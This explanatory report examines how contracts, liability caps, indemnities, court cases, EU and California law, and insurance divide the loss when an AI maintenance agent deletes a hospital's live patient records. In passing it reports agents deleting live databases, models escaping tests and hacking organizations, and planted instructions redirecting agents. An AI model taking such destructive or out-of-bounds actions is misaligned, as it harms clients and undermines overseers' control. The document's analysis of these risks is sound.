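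European and UK data protection law gives the hospital some leverage over the firm. The hospital is usually the controller of its patients' data, and the firm is its processor, handling the data on its behalf. A processor must give the controller the information needed to show that it is meeting its duties, and must allow audits. It also needs the controller's authorization before it brings in another processor, which would include the vendor, and the developer too if it receives prompts containing patient data. These rights concern the handling of personal data and do not give the hospital a general right to see an agent's logs.

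**Vendors' confidentiality.** A vendor may refuse to show its logs because they contain other clients' data, or standing instructions it wants to keep from competitors. Giving every record a task identifier largely solves the first problem, since the vendor can then extract only the hospital's records. An independent examiner could read the instructions under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they barred the deletion. The vendor should deposit a fingerprint of each version of the instructions when it comes into use, so that the examiner can confirm which text was in force that night.

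In December 2026, Parnes (2026) argued in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook appears to be *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The agencies published the document in October, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from tests and hacked real organizations that summer, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

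The document advises companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and provide information. Its ten practices include collecting and retaining evidence and coordinating with affected parties. All ten are voluntary, so a hospital cannot use them to compel anyone to hand over a log. They are also written mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to those that deploy agents.

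The hospital might not even be able to show that the guidance covers its case. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator had set. They count actions that result from a planted instruction as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. To know which kind of event destroyed its records, the hospital would have to see the text the agent had read, which the vendor holds.

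NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future tasks. The bulletin announces NIST's November report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

Keeping more records will not help if nobody can search them. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data to go through. In its August 2026 logging guidance, CISA asks federal agencies whether they could use their logs during an attack, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. A hospital could test its service firm in the same way before anything goes wrong, by picking a harmless task from last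 month and asking the firm to produce, within a day, the alert that started it, the agent that carried it out, the instructions the agent followed, and the entry that gave the agent permission.

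## How contracts divide the loss

Suppose deleting volume 17 costs the hospital $4 million: $2.4 million to rebuild the records and $1.6 million in lost income from cancelled appointments. Good logs may show whose decision caused the deletion, but how much the hospital recovers depends largely on the terms it agreed with the service firm, perhaps years earlier.

### Three contracts, one of them with the hospital

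The service firm has contracts with the hospital and the agent vendor, and the vendor has a contract with the model developer. Normally, only a party to a contract can claim under it, so the hospital claims from the firm, which can try to recover some of the money from the vendor.

Vendors write their terms to avoid claims from their customers' clients. ConnectWise sells AI agents and remote management software to service firms. Its *Master Agreement* (2026) bars the firms' clients from suing ConnectWise and directs their claims to the service firm. Because those clients have not signed the agreement, it also requires each firm's client contracts to protect ConnectWise at least as well as the agreement does. The hospital's own maintenance contract may therefore protect a vendor the hospital has never dealt with.

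Sometimes a client has a contract with the vendor that it may never have read. ConnectWise (2025) let service firms accept its terms for cloud backup and security services on a client's behalf, and those terms bound the client as if it had signed them. The client had to give ConnectWise whatever access the services required, including administrator access. ConnectWise accepted no liability for the deletion of the client's data.

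### What "as is" leaves out

A supplier that sells a product or service "as is" gives no warranty (a promise about what it will do) beyond any stated in the contract. ConnectWise (2026) supplies its AI agents on this basis and makes the service firm solely responsible for "decisions, actions, and outcomes resulting from use of the AI Services". It also requires human oversight for business decisions, so a firm that lets the agent work unattended at night may weaken its claim against the vendor.

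Model developers use similar language. Anthropic provides its model "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service* and leaves customers to judge whether the output suits their purpose and when a person should review it. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would materially match their documentation but did not warrant that they would meet a customer's requirements. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI tells customers who use its agent features, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." CloudBees, which makes tools for software developers, also leaves customers to decide whether an agent's operations are appropriate.

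*Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article from the American law firm Faegre Drinker, traces the problem to contracts written for online software subscriptions. These contracts usually promise that the software will be available, but the buyer of an agent is paying for a task to be done correctly. The hospital's storage agent could delete volume 17 and still meet a promise of 99.9% availability.

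Service firms can use "as is" terms too. Rock Technology, an American service firm, applies them in its standard *Master Services Agreement* (2026) to other companies' products and services, which can include monitoring software, backups and help desks. For these, the firm states that "we are not and cannot be responsible for any defect, act, omission, or failure". It also warns clients that it will not always identify which services come from another company.

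If the hospital had signed such a contract, it would argue that the firm had configured the agent badly, which is a fault in the firm's own work. The firm would answer that the vendor's product had failed. If the firm won that argument, the hospital could bear the whole $4 million, no matter how high the liability cap was.

### Lost income and lost data

Contracts commonly let a client recover direct losses and exclude indirect ones. The cost of rebuilding the records is probably direct, because it follows immediately from the deletion. Income lost from cancelled appointments is harder to classify, and its classification depends on the contract's wording and the country's law. Rock Technology avoids the question by naming lost revenue and lost profits among the losses it will not pay for.

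Some suppliers also exclude lost data by name. ConnectWise does so for its AI agents, and Anthropic lists data among its excluded losses. The British law firm Clifford Chance objects in *Agentic AI* (2026) that these exclusions cover the very harms a defective agent is likely to cause, and gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database.

A higher cap does not help the hospital recover a loss that the contract excludes. Before negotiating the cap, the hospital should therefore have the contract list the recoverable costs, such as restoring data, hiring temporary staff and notifying patients.

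### The caps

A liability cap is the most that one party to a contract must pay the other for a loss. Suppliers usually tie it to their fees, and the published terms vary widely.

| Supplier and customer | Most the supplier owes | Lost data |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Technology to its client | The greatest of six months' fees for the service concerned, $10,000, or what its insurance pays | Not excluded by name, but only direct losses count |
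| ConnectWise to a service firm, for AI agents | Twelve months' fees for the AI services | Excluded |
| ConnectWise to a service firm, for zofiQ, its service-desk AI | The greater of $500 or two months' fees | Excluded |
| Anthropic to an agent vendor | Twelve months' fees | Excluded |
| OpenAI to an agent vendor (May 2025 terms) | Twelve months' payments | Not excluded by name, but indirect losses generally are |

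The zofiQ terms are the least generous, and they also make the service firm assume "all risks arising from reliance on AI outputs" (ConnectWise, 2026). Some caps have exceptions. Rock Technology's and OpenAI's, for instance, do not apply to gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake).

Larger clients often negotiate two liability caps. According to *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the ordinary cap is generally a multiple of the charges, and a much higher cap applies to breaches of data security and privacy duties. Lawyers call the higher one a super cap.

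It may be unclear which cap applies. Loeb & Loeb give the example of a security contractor that fails to install a protection properly, which leads to a data breach. The contractor can argue for the lower cap despite the breach, because it broke its promise to perform the service. The hospital could face the same argument, because nobody stole its records and the firm could call the deletion a maintenance error. The hospital can prevent this with a contract that applies the higher cap to any loss, corruption or deletion of its data, whatever the cause.

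### Dividing the $4 million

Let *L* be the loss that the contract covers, *C₁* the firm's cap with the hospital and *C₂* the vendor's cap with the firm. If each supplier is liable, the payments are:

```
Firm pays hospital:  S = min(L, C₁)
Vendor pays firm:    V = min(S, C₂)
```

The hospital bears the part of the loss that *S* does not cover, and the firm bears *S* − *V*. Suppose the hospital pays the firm $300,000 a year, and the vendor's liability is capped at $40,000, the amount the firm pays each year for the agent.

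| Firm's cap with the hospital | Hospital bears | Firm bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees ($150,000) | $3,850,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 |
| One year's fees ($300,000) | $3,700,000 | $260,000 | $40,000 |
| Five years' fees for lost data ($1.5 million) | $2,500,000 | $1,460,000 | $40,000 |

Excluding the $1.6 million of lost income would not change these figures, because the remaining $2.4 million is still more than any of the firm's caps. The exclusion would matter only if the hospital negotiated a cap above $2.4 million.

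The vendor's $40,000 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the vendor accepts any liability for lost data. Under terms like ConnectWise's, the firm might recover nothing and bear the full $1.5 million in the last row. The table omits the model developer because the vendor would face another "as is" clause, and perhaps another exclusion of lost data, if it asked the developer for a share of the $40,000.

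The firm can also lose its claim by reporting a loss too late. ConnectWise accepts no liability for a loss unless the firm reports it in writing within 45 days of the event that gave rise to the claim. If the agent deleted a patient's scan and nobody noticed until her next appointment three months later, the firm could owe the hospital money and have no claim against the vendor.

The firm can lose far more when one mistake reaches many clients. If it has 25 clients like the hospital, each with a $1.5 million cap, a bad instruction that deletes data at all of them could cost the firm $37.5 million, compared with the $7.5 million in annual revenue it receives from them. The vendor's cap covers all the firm's claims together, so the vendor would still owe at most $40,000. The firm would probably become insolvent, and the hospital might collect only a fraction of the $1.5 million it negotiated.

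### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually one that results from an outsider's claim. For example, a patient whose operation was delayed might sue the hospital, which would want the firm or the vendor to pay.

AI suppliers' standard indemnities rarely cover such a claim. Anthropic protects its customers against claims that their use of the model infringed intellectual property rights. ConnectWise covers patent and copyright claims, but covers claims for injury or death only if they result from its gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, so an ordinary mistake by an agent would not qualify.

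Under the same agreement, the service firm promises ConnectWise much more protection than it receives. It must cover claims that its own clients bring against ConnectWise over the firm's use of the products, as well as outsiders' claims that arise from the firm's actions "in excess of the authority granted to you by any End User" (a client). The second obligation resembles the rule of attenuation, since a firm that lets an agent do more than the client allowed must cover the resulting claims.

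ConnectWise's limit on liability does not apply to these indemnities, so the firm could end up paying more than its own cap. Suppose the hospital recovered $1.5 million from the firm, then sued the vendor for negligence and won the other $2.5 million. Under terms like these, the vendor could demand that $2.5 million from the firm, which would end up paying all $4 million. The firm's best protection would be a clause in the hospital's contract barring the suit against the vendor, so the firm has its own reason to pass the vendor's terms on to the hospital.

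Clients can also take on more liability than their suppliers. In Rock Technology's contract, each side promises to cover losses from its own breach, but only the firm's promise is capped.

### Choosing the vendor and checking its work

A hospital that cannot recover much from a vendor may at least want a say in which vendor the firm uses. Rock Technology selects its outside providers and can replace them at its sole discretion, as long as the service does not materially suffer. The firm could therefore switch to a different agent without asking its clients.

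Requiring the client to approve every change might delay urgent fixes. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, suggests agreeing on criteria in advance, such as a list of platforms or a set of security requirements. The contractor could freely use any tool that met them. Other tools would need the client's approval within a fixed time, and the contract would state how the contractor's liability changed if it went ahead without approval.

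Audit rights often belong to the vendor rather than the hospital. ConnectWise can audit how a service firm uses zofiQ, including how many users it has. Faegre Drinker note that subscription contracts usually let the vendor audit the customer but don't let the customer audit the vendor's systems. The service firm cannot pass on a right it never received, so an audit clause in the hospital's contract may cover only the firm. Mayer Brown advise clients to secure a contractual right to see agents' logs, instructions and model versions, and to keep that right for a period after the contract ends.

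Even good logs may carry little weight if the contract treats the contractor's records as final. If anyone besides Rock Technology has administrator access, the firm disclaims responsibility for administrator-level activity that it neither performed directly nor authorized in writing. The client agrees that the firm's business records are "final and determinative proof" of whether it performed or authorized the activity. This clause would normally apply to a hospital with its own IT manager. If a storage agent and a technician shared an account, the firm's records could decide the matter even if the hospital's own logs suggested otherwise, so a hospital should refuse the sentence that makes those records final.

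### Three ways to buy an agent's work

Mayer Brown distinguishes three ways for a company to adopt agents. The company can buy and run the tools itself, pay a provider that uses agents in its own service, or hire an integrator to build agents into the company's systems. The arrangement affects who can prevent a mistake and who has promised to pay for it.

| Arrangement | Who controls the agent | Who controls its permissions | Where the loss tends to fall |
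|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital licenses the agent | Hospital, within the vendor's design | Hospital | Mostly on the hospital, under "as is" terms |
| Service firm sells an outcome and uses its own agent | Service firm and its vendor | Hospital sets the outer limit, and the firm can narrow it | On the firm up to its cap, then on the hospital |
| Integrator builds the agent in the hospital's environment | Integrator during the build, then whoever operates it | Hospital, usually on the integrator's advice | Depends on which decision caused the failure |

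If the hospital licenses the agent itself, it contracts directly with the vendor and can read the terms before it buys. It can also choose the agent's instructions and approval rules. But it needs staff who understand agents, and if those staff make a mistake, it has no service firm to claim from. PocketOS was in this position when its coding agent deleted its database.

**Buying an outcome.** The firm might promise that the hospital's storage will never fill up and that maintenance will never delete live data. Faegre Drinker favor this model when vendors won't guarantee an agent's performance, because the provider answers for the quality of the work as it would if people had done it. They would also require the provider to disclose its agents and get approval for what each one does. Mayer Brown (2026) also base their terms for agents on contracts for outsourced business services. The hospital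 loses the provider's responsibility for quality if the contract treats the agent as another company's product and supplies it "as is".

**Hiring an integrator.** Mayer Brown examines an arrangement in which the client contracts directly with the companies that supply the AI tools, and an integrator configures and connects the tools. An integrator that works by the hour at the client's direction may promise no result, while one paid a fixed price for a working system takes on more risk and charges for it. Because an agent can behave differently each time, Mayer Brown suggests basing acceptance on its success rate over an agreed set of test cases instead of on one successful test.

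Responsibility can become unclear once the hospital takes over a finished system. If the agent deletes a volume six months later, the cause may be the integrator's design, a model update or a permission the hospital added. Mayer Brown would excuse a contractor because of a client's omission only if the contractor had promptly reported the omission and could show that it caused the failure. A log of changes since the handover would help establish the cause.

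### Who should pay

Clients argue that whoever chose and configured the agent should pay for its mistakes. The hospital did not select the vendor, cannot read the agent's instructions, and may not know that an agent did the work. Loeb & Loeb report that clients expect security contractors to stand behind the products they use and to verify what their AI tools produce. If the contractor pays nothing for a mistake, it also has less reason to test the agent or to hire someone to approve deletions.

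Service firms answer that clients set the permissions, as the hospital's IT manager did before the deletion of volume 17. They also argue that their fees are too small to cover unlimited liability. If, for illustration, the chance of a $4 million loss were 1% a year, unlimited liability would cost the firm an average of $40,000 a year, or 13% of the hospital's fees. A $1.5 million cap would reduce that average to $15,000, and a $300,000 cap would reduce it to $3,000. The firm has little basis for a better estimate than the invented 1%. Mayer Brown acknowledge that neither side of an integration deal can model the risk well, and that the fees may be small compared with the harm.

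On these figures, raising the cap from $300,000 to $1.5 million would add $12,000 to the firm's average annual cost, so the hospital could offer to pay somewhat more than that for the higher cap. The firm would want a margin because one bad year could ruin it.

Mayer Brown propose matching responsibility to control, so that a party bears more of the risk from decisions it had the right and practical ability to make. For volume 17, this would divide the blame among the hospital, which granted the permission, the firm, which chose to run deletions without approval, and the vendor, which wrote the standing instructions. Any of them could have prevented the loss. The principle favors a client that had no practical way to judge the firm's request for broad access, and a firm whose client granted the access against its advice.

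Each party also knows different things. The hospital knows which volumes matter and what losing them would cost. The firm can see how the agent behaves at its other clients, while the vendor may see failures across hundreds of firms and is best placed to notice a pattern. On this test the vendor's $40,000 cap looks too low, since a company that pays almost nothing for failures has less reason to look for them or warn its customers. Vendors can fairly reply that they don't know what each customer connects to the agent, and that one faulty update could bring claims from all their customers at once. A higher cap that applied only to faults in the vendor's own updates and instructions would partly answer this objection.

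The party with the most control or information is not necessarily the one that can pay. The hospital's most direct contract is with the service firm, which may be the smallest company in the chain. Making that firm liable for $4 million does little for the hospital if the firm has only $500,000 and no suitable insurance (the next section covers insurance). The vendor and the developer may have more money, but a small firm has little power to change their standard terms. Clifford Chance concede that customers may be unable to negotiate terms for off-the-shelf tools, and advise those with weak protection to limit what the agent can do.

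For the hospital, a protected backup could be worth more than a higher cap. If the backup reduced the loss from $4 million to $200,000, a cap of one year's fees would cover the whole loss, as long as the contract did not exclude lost data. The contract should also state who maintains the backup and tests that it can be restored. If that is the firm's job and the backup fails, the firm has a much weaker case that the hospital should bear the remaining $3.8 million.

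## What courts, statutes and insurers add to the contract

A claim depends on general law when the parties have no contract with each other, as with a patient and the service firm, or the hospital and the agent vendor. Courts also decide whether a liability cap is enforceable, and insurers may pay some of the remaining loss.

### Who answers for an agent's act

Software is not a legal person, so courts generally treat what a program does as the conduct of whoever used it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

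When people do the work, liability depends on two older rules. The first, vicarious liability, makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a technician carelessly deletes volume 17, her firm is liable even if it trained and supervised her well. The second, the independent-contractor rule, means that a company that hires an outside business is usually not liable for that business's carelessness. A service firm is normally an independent contractor, so a patient harmed by its technician would claim against the firm. The patient could claim against the hospital only under an exception, for instance if the hospital chose the firm carelessly, controlled how it worked, or owed the patient a duty that the law does not let it delegate.

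Vicarious liability doesn't cover an AI agent's mistakes, because it requires a person who did wrong, and software can't be negligent in law. A court would ask whether the firm was careless in choosing, configuring, testing or supervising the agent. A firm that took every reasonable precaution would therefore be liable for its technician's mistake but might not be liable in negligence for the same mistake by its AI agent.

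Some legal scholars would close this gap by making companies liable for their AI agents as they are for employees. The client's loss is the same either way, and a firm should not escape liability by replacing technicians with software. But it is hard to decide what counts as a wrong by software. If courts compared each act with what a careful technician would have done, an agent that made fewer but stranger mistakes than people might be found at fault more often than its overall record justified. A contract can avoid this problem, because a firm that promises never to delete live data breaks that promise whether a person or an agent deletes it.

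People outside a contract can sometimes sue the contractor directly. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) describes a suit against Movate, a contractor to the education software company PowerSchool, over a breach that exposed personal information of nearly 50 million students and teachers. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let students and teachers pursue claims including negligence and negligent hiring and supervision. The ruling did not find Movate at fault. If patients could bring similar claims against a service firm, the liability cap in the hospital's contract would not bind them.

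### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those words cover the model developer, the agent vendor and the service firm, and also the hospital if a patient sues it. Baker Botts, an American law firm, says some AI developers had tried to raise this defence.

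The law does not make anyone automatically liable, so the hospital would still have to prove its case, for instance by showing that the firm had been careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, notes that state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Labor unions were among the bill's supporters, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

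Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. For volume 17, the firm could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could point to the permission the hospital's IT manager granted on 14 November. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent mistaking live records for a copy. This foreseeability argument is close to the one the law forbids, and courts will have to distinguish the two. It has also become harder to make since agents deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS.

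### Clorox v. Cognizant

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes a case involving human agents. Clorox, an American maker of household goods, hired the technology company Cognizant in 2013 to run its employee service desk, which reset passwords among other tasks. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 an intruder phoned, posed as an employee and received credentials without answering any questions to verify his identity. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing*, the complaint says this happened several times in one day and that Cognizant then mishandled the response.

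Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. It claimed losses of $380 million, including more than $49 million in remedial costs, according to Business Today's *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M* (2025). TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Clorox also wants punitive damages.

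In response to Clorox's lawsuit, Cognizant said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had performed them reasonably, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Atkins's *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the case continue. By early December, no court had decided whether Cognizant was liable.

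A firm whose AI agent resets passwords could face the same claims, since a contract that requires an identity check applies whether a person or a program skips it. Clorox's complaint quotes partial transcripts of the calls, and an agent's session log could serve the same purpose. Gross negligence might be easier to claim against a firm that used an agent. A worker who skips a check may have made an isolated lapse, but if the firm set up its agent without any check, every caller at every client could exploit the omission. Liability caps often do not apply to gross negligence, so a finding of it could matter more financially than the rest of the contract.

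The parties would also argue about scope again. A firm would have a stronger defence if it had told the hospital in writing which services the hospital was not buying, as the joint advisory of 2022 recommends.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Fulton County, Georgia, on 25 October, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. It seeks about $500 million.

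In a ruling on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss on 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue its gross negligence claim because Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. Georgia's courts can dismiss a complaint only if they are certain that no claim is possible, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of who will win.

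She also allowed a computer trespass claim. Delta argues that the update bypassed safeguards and put unauthorized, untested code on its machines. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike maintains that it had authorization and that Georgia law bars Delta's tort claims (claims for a civil wrong rather than a broken contract). Suppliers often make the second argument because many courts will not let a company use negligence law to recover purely financial losses that its contract already governs.

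News reports differ on the fraud claim. Transportation Today lists it among the dismissed claims, while The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower version survived, alleging that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". Both reports can be right if the judge dismissed only part of the claim.

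The liability cap may matter more than any single claim. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected a judge to reject Delta's case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". If damages were limited to $5 million, Delta would recover 1% of what it seeks. Many American courts refuse to enforce a cap that protects a grossly negligent party, so Delta has a strong reason to try to prove gross negligence. No court had decided the merits of the case by early December 2026.

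An agent vendor that sent new standing instructions to every client without first testing them on one would invite the same accusation of gross negligence. Delta's trespass claim also raises the question of whether permission to run a supplier's agent covers every later change to it. A hospital that approved the March version of an agent might argue that it never approved the April one, and the vendor would reply that the contract allowed updates. A clause listing which changes need consent would settle the point more cheaply than a trial.

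Passengers did worse than Delta. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed a ruling for CrowdStrike in May, apparently in the same litigation. Federal airline law would not block similar claims by a hospital's patients.

### When one party allows access and the owner refuses it

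The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue. In a delegation chain, one party may allow what another has forbidden. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tested a simple version of this conflict.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

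Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found Amazon likely to show that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorization, regardless of what users had permitted. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook accounts with their users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

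The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says it was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to agents of this kind. The court held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had done so through their own browsers. The assistant was "a tool, not a person". The court did not hold that the users' permission outweighed Amazon's refusal. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

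Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung had suggested another view at the hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. The court decided the appeal by choosing between the two views, and that choice depends on which machine sends the request.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit went back to the trial court. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the appeals judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort and said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against users.

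Unlike Comet, a maintenance agent often runs on the vendor's or the service firm's servers and calls the client's systems directly, with no hospital employee's browser in between. Ropes & Gray warn that this design may lead to a different result. Suppose the hospital lets the firm's technicians in but forbids AI tools, and the firm's agent signs in anyway. The firm has allowed the access but the hospital, which owns the system, has refused it, so the situation resembles *Power Ventures* more than Comet.

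The hospital's case would be stronger if it had enforced the ban technically. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to her, but not by misusing information she may lawfully obtain. A rule that is written in a policy document but not enforced by the sign-in system may therefore support little more than a contract claim.

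The CFAA applies poorly to the deletion of volume 17, because the firm's account had permission to delete volumes and nobody intended to destroy patient records. Clients have still cited the statute in disputes with service firms. Maritz (2019), for example, cited both the CFAA and a services agreement in an earlier complaint against Cognizant.

If the toolmaker does not access a system, the tool's user may be the one who does. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asked where the ruling left Perplexity's users. In contract maintenance, the user would probably be the service firm, which would then be responsible for access that the vendor's software carried out in the firm's name.

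### What European law adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's own servers. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. An agent vendor would count as a manufacturer, and the model developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The vendor is also liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and no contract term can exclude this liability.

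The injured person rarely has the vendor's records, so courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. Courts may presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

None of this would repay the hospital's $4 million. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Volume 17 held professional data, so its loss is not covered. A patient whose condition worsened because the deletion delayed her treatment could claim against the vendor, but the hospital would still depend on its contract and national law. The directive does not cover the service firm's ordinary work either, because maintenance is a service, but a firm that substantially modifies an agent outside the vendor's control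 can count as its manufacturer.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hospitals in Germany and Spain, for example, therefore still have to rely on their own countries' rules about proving fault.

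The AI Act regulates how companies make and use AI, and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. Under the Act, a provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is one that uses a system under its own authority. The vendor would be the provider and the service firm probably the deployer. If the firm sold the agent under its own brand, it could become a provider too. The hospital might also be a deployer if it directed the agent's work.

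Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Providers must build in logging and the means for human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties past their original start in August 2026. Routine storage maintenance is not on the high-risk list. The list does include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, so an agent that controls a large data centre's cooling might qualify.

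The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it, but doesn't entitle the hospital to the same information, which it may need to answer its own regulator. Clifford Chance points out that technology contracts often make the customer responsible for legal compliance even though the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves.

### Insurance for ordinary mistakes and for AI

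Three common kinds of policy could respond to the deletion. Wording varies, and the table gives typical terms.

| Policy | Usual buyer | What it might pay | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional liability, often called technology errors and omissions | Service firm, vendor | The hospital's claim for careless maintenance | Liability the firm accepted by contract beyond what the law imposes |
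| Cyber | Hospital, service firm | Restoring data, and income lost during an interruption | Some policies require an attack or unauthorized access |
| General liability | All of them | A patient's claim for physical injury | Lost electronic data, and now sometimes AI |

The hospital should check what triggers its cyber cover. A policy that pays only after unauthorized access may not cover an agent that used valid credentials, and the log entry showing that the IT manager granted the permission would help the insurer refuse the claim. Many insurers also sell "system failure" cover, which pays for some accidental outages, but the hospital would need that cover to include deletions by a contractor.

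The service firm's policy has a limit that all its clients may have to share. If one bad instruction reached 25 hospitals and the firm had $5 million of cover for the year, the hospitals would get an average of $200,000 each, well below the $1.5 million cap each had negotiated. Legal costs often come out of the same limit, which would leave even less.

The contract can also affect what an insurer recovers. After paying the hospital, its insurer can usually take over the hospital's claim against the firm, a right called subrogation. The insurer gets no better claim than the hospital had, so the cap applies to it too, and some contracts waive subrogation altogether.

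A client cannot expect to be paid twice for the same loss. United Airlines' cyber insurer told an Illinois court that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Clorox recorded insurance recoveries for the 2023 attack before it sued Cognizant, but its accounts do not show how those payments affect what it can recover in court.

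**Exclusions for AI.** In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopted this wording could refuse to pay a claim from a patient harmed by an AI agent's mistake. The exclusion would make little difference to a claim for deleted data, because general liability policies rarely covered data before.

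The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. This exclusion is more dangerous for a service firm, because the hospital's claim would normally fall under the professional policy. A firm could accept liability up to $1.5 million, hold a professional policy with a higher limit, and still have no cover for anything its agent did. The certificate of insurance that firms give clients usually shows the limits but not the exclusions, so the hospital should ask for the full policy wording.

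Some insurers cover AI risks that others exclude. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling liability cover for AI errors with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, insures agents and tests them against a standard. The tests could help a small hospital that cannot examine an agent itself, but their value depends on whether the insured version is still in use.

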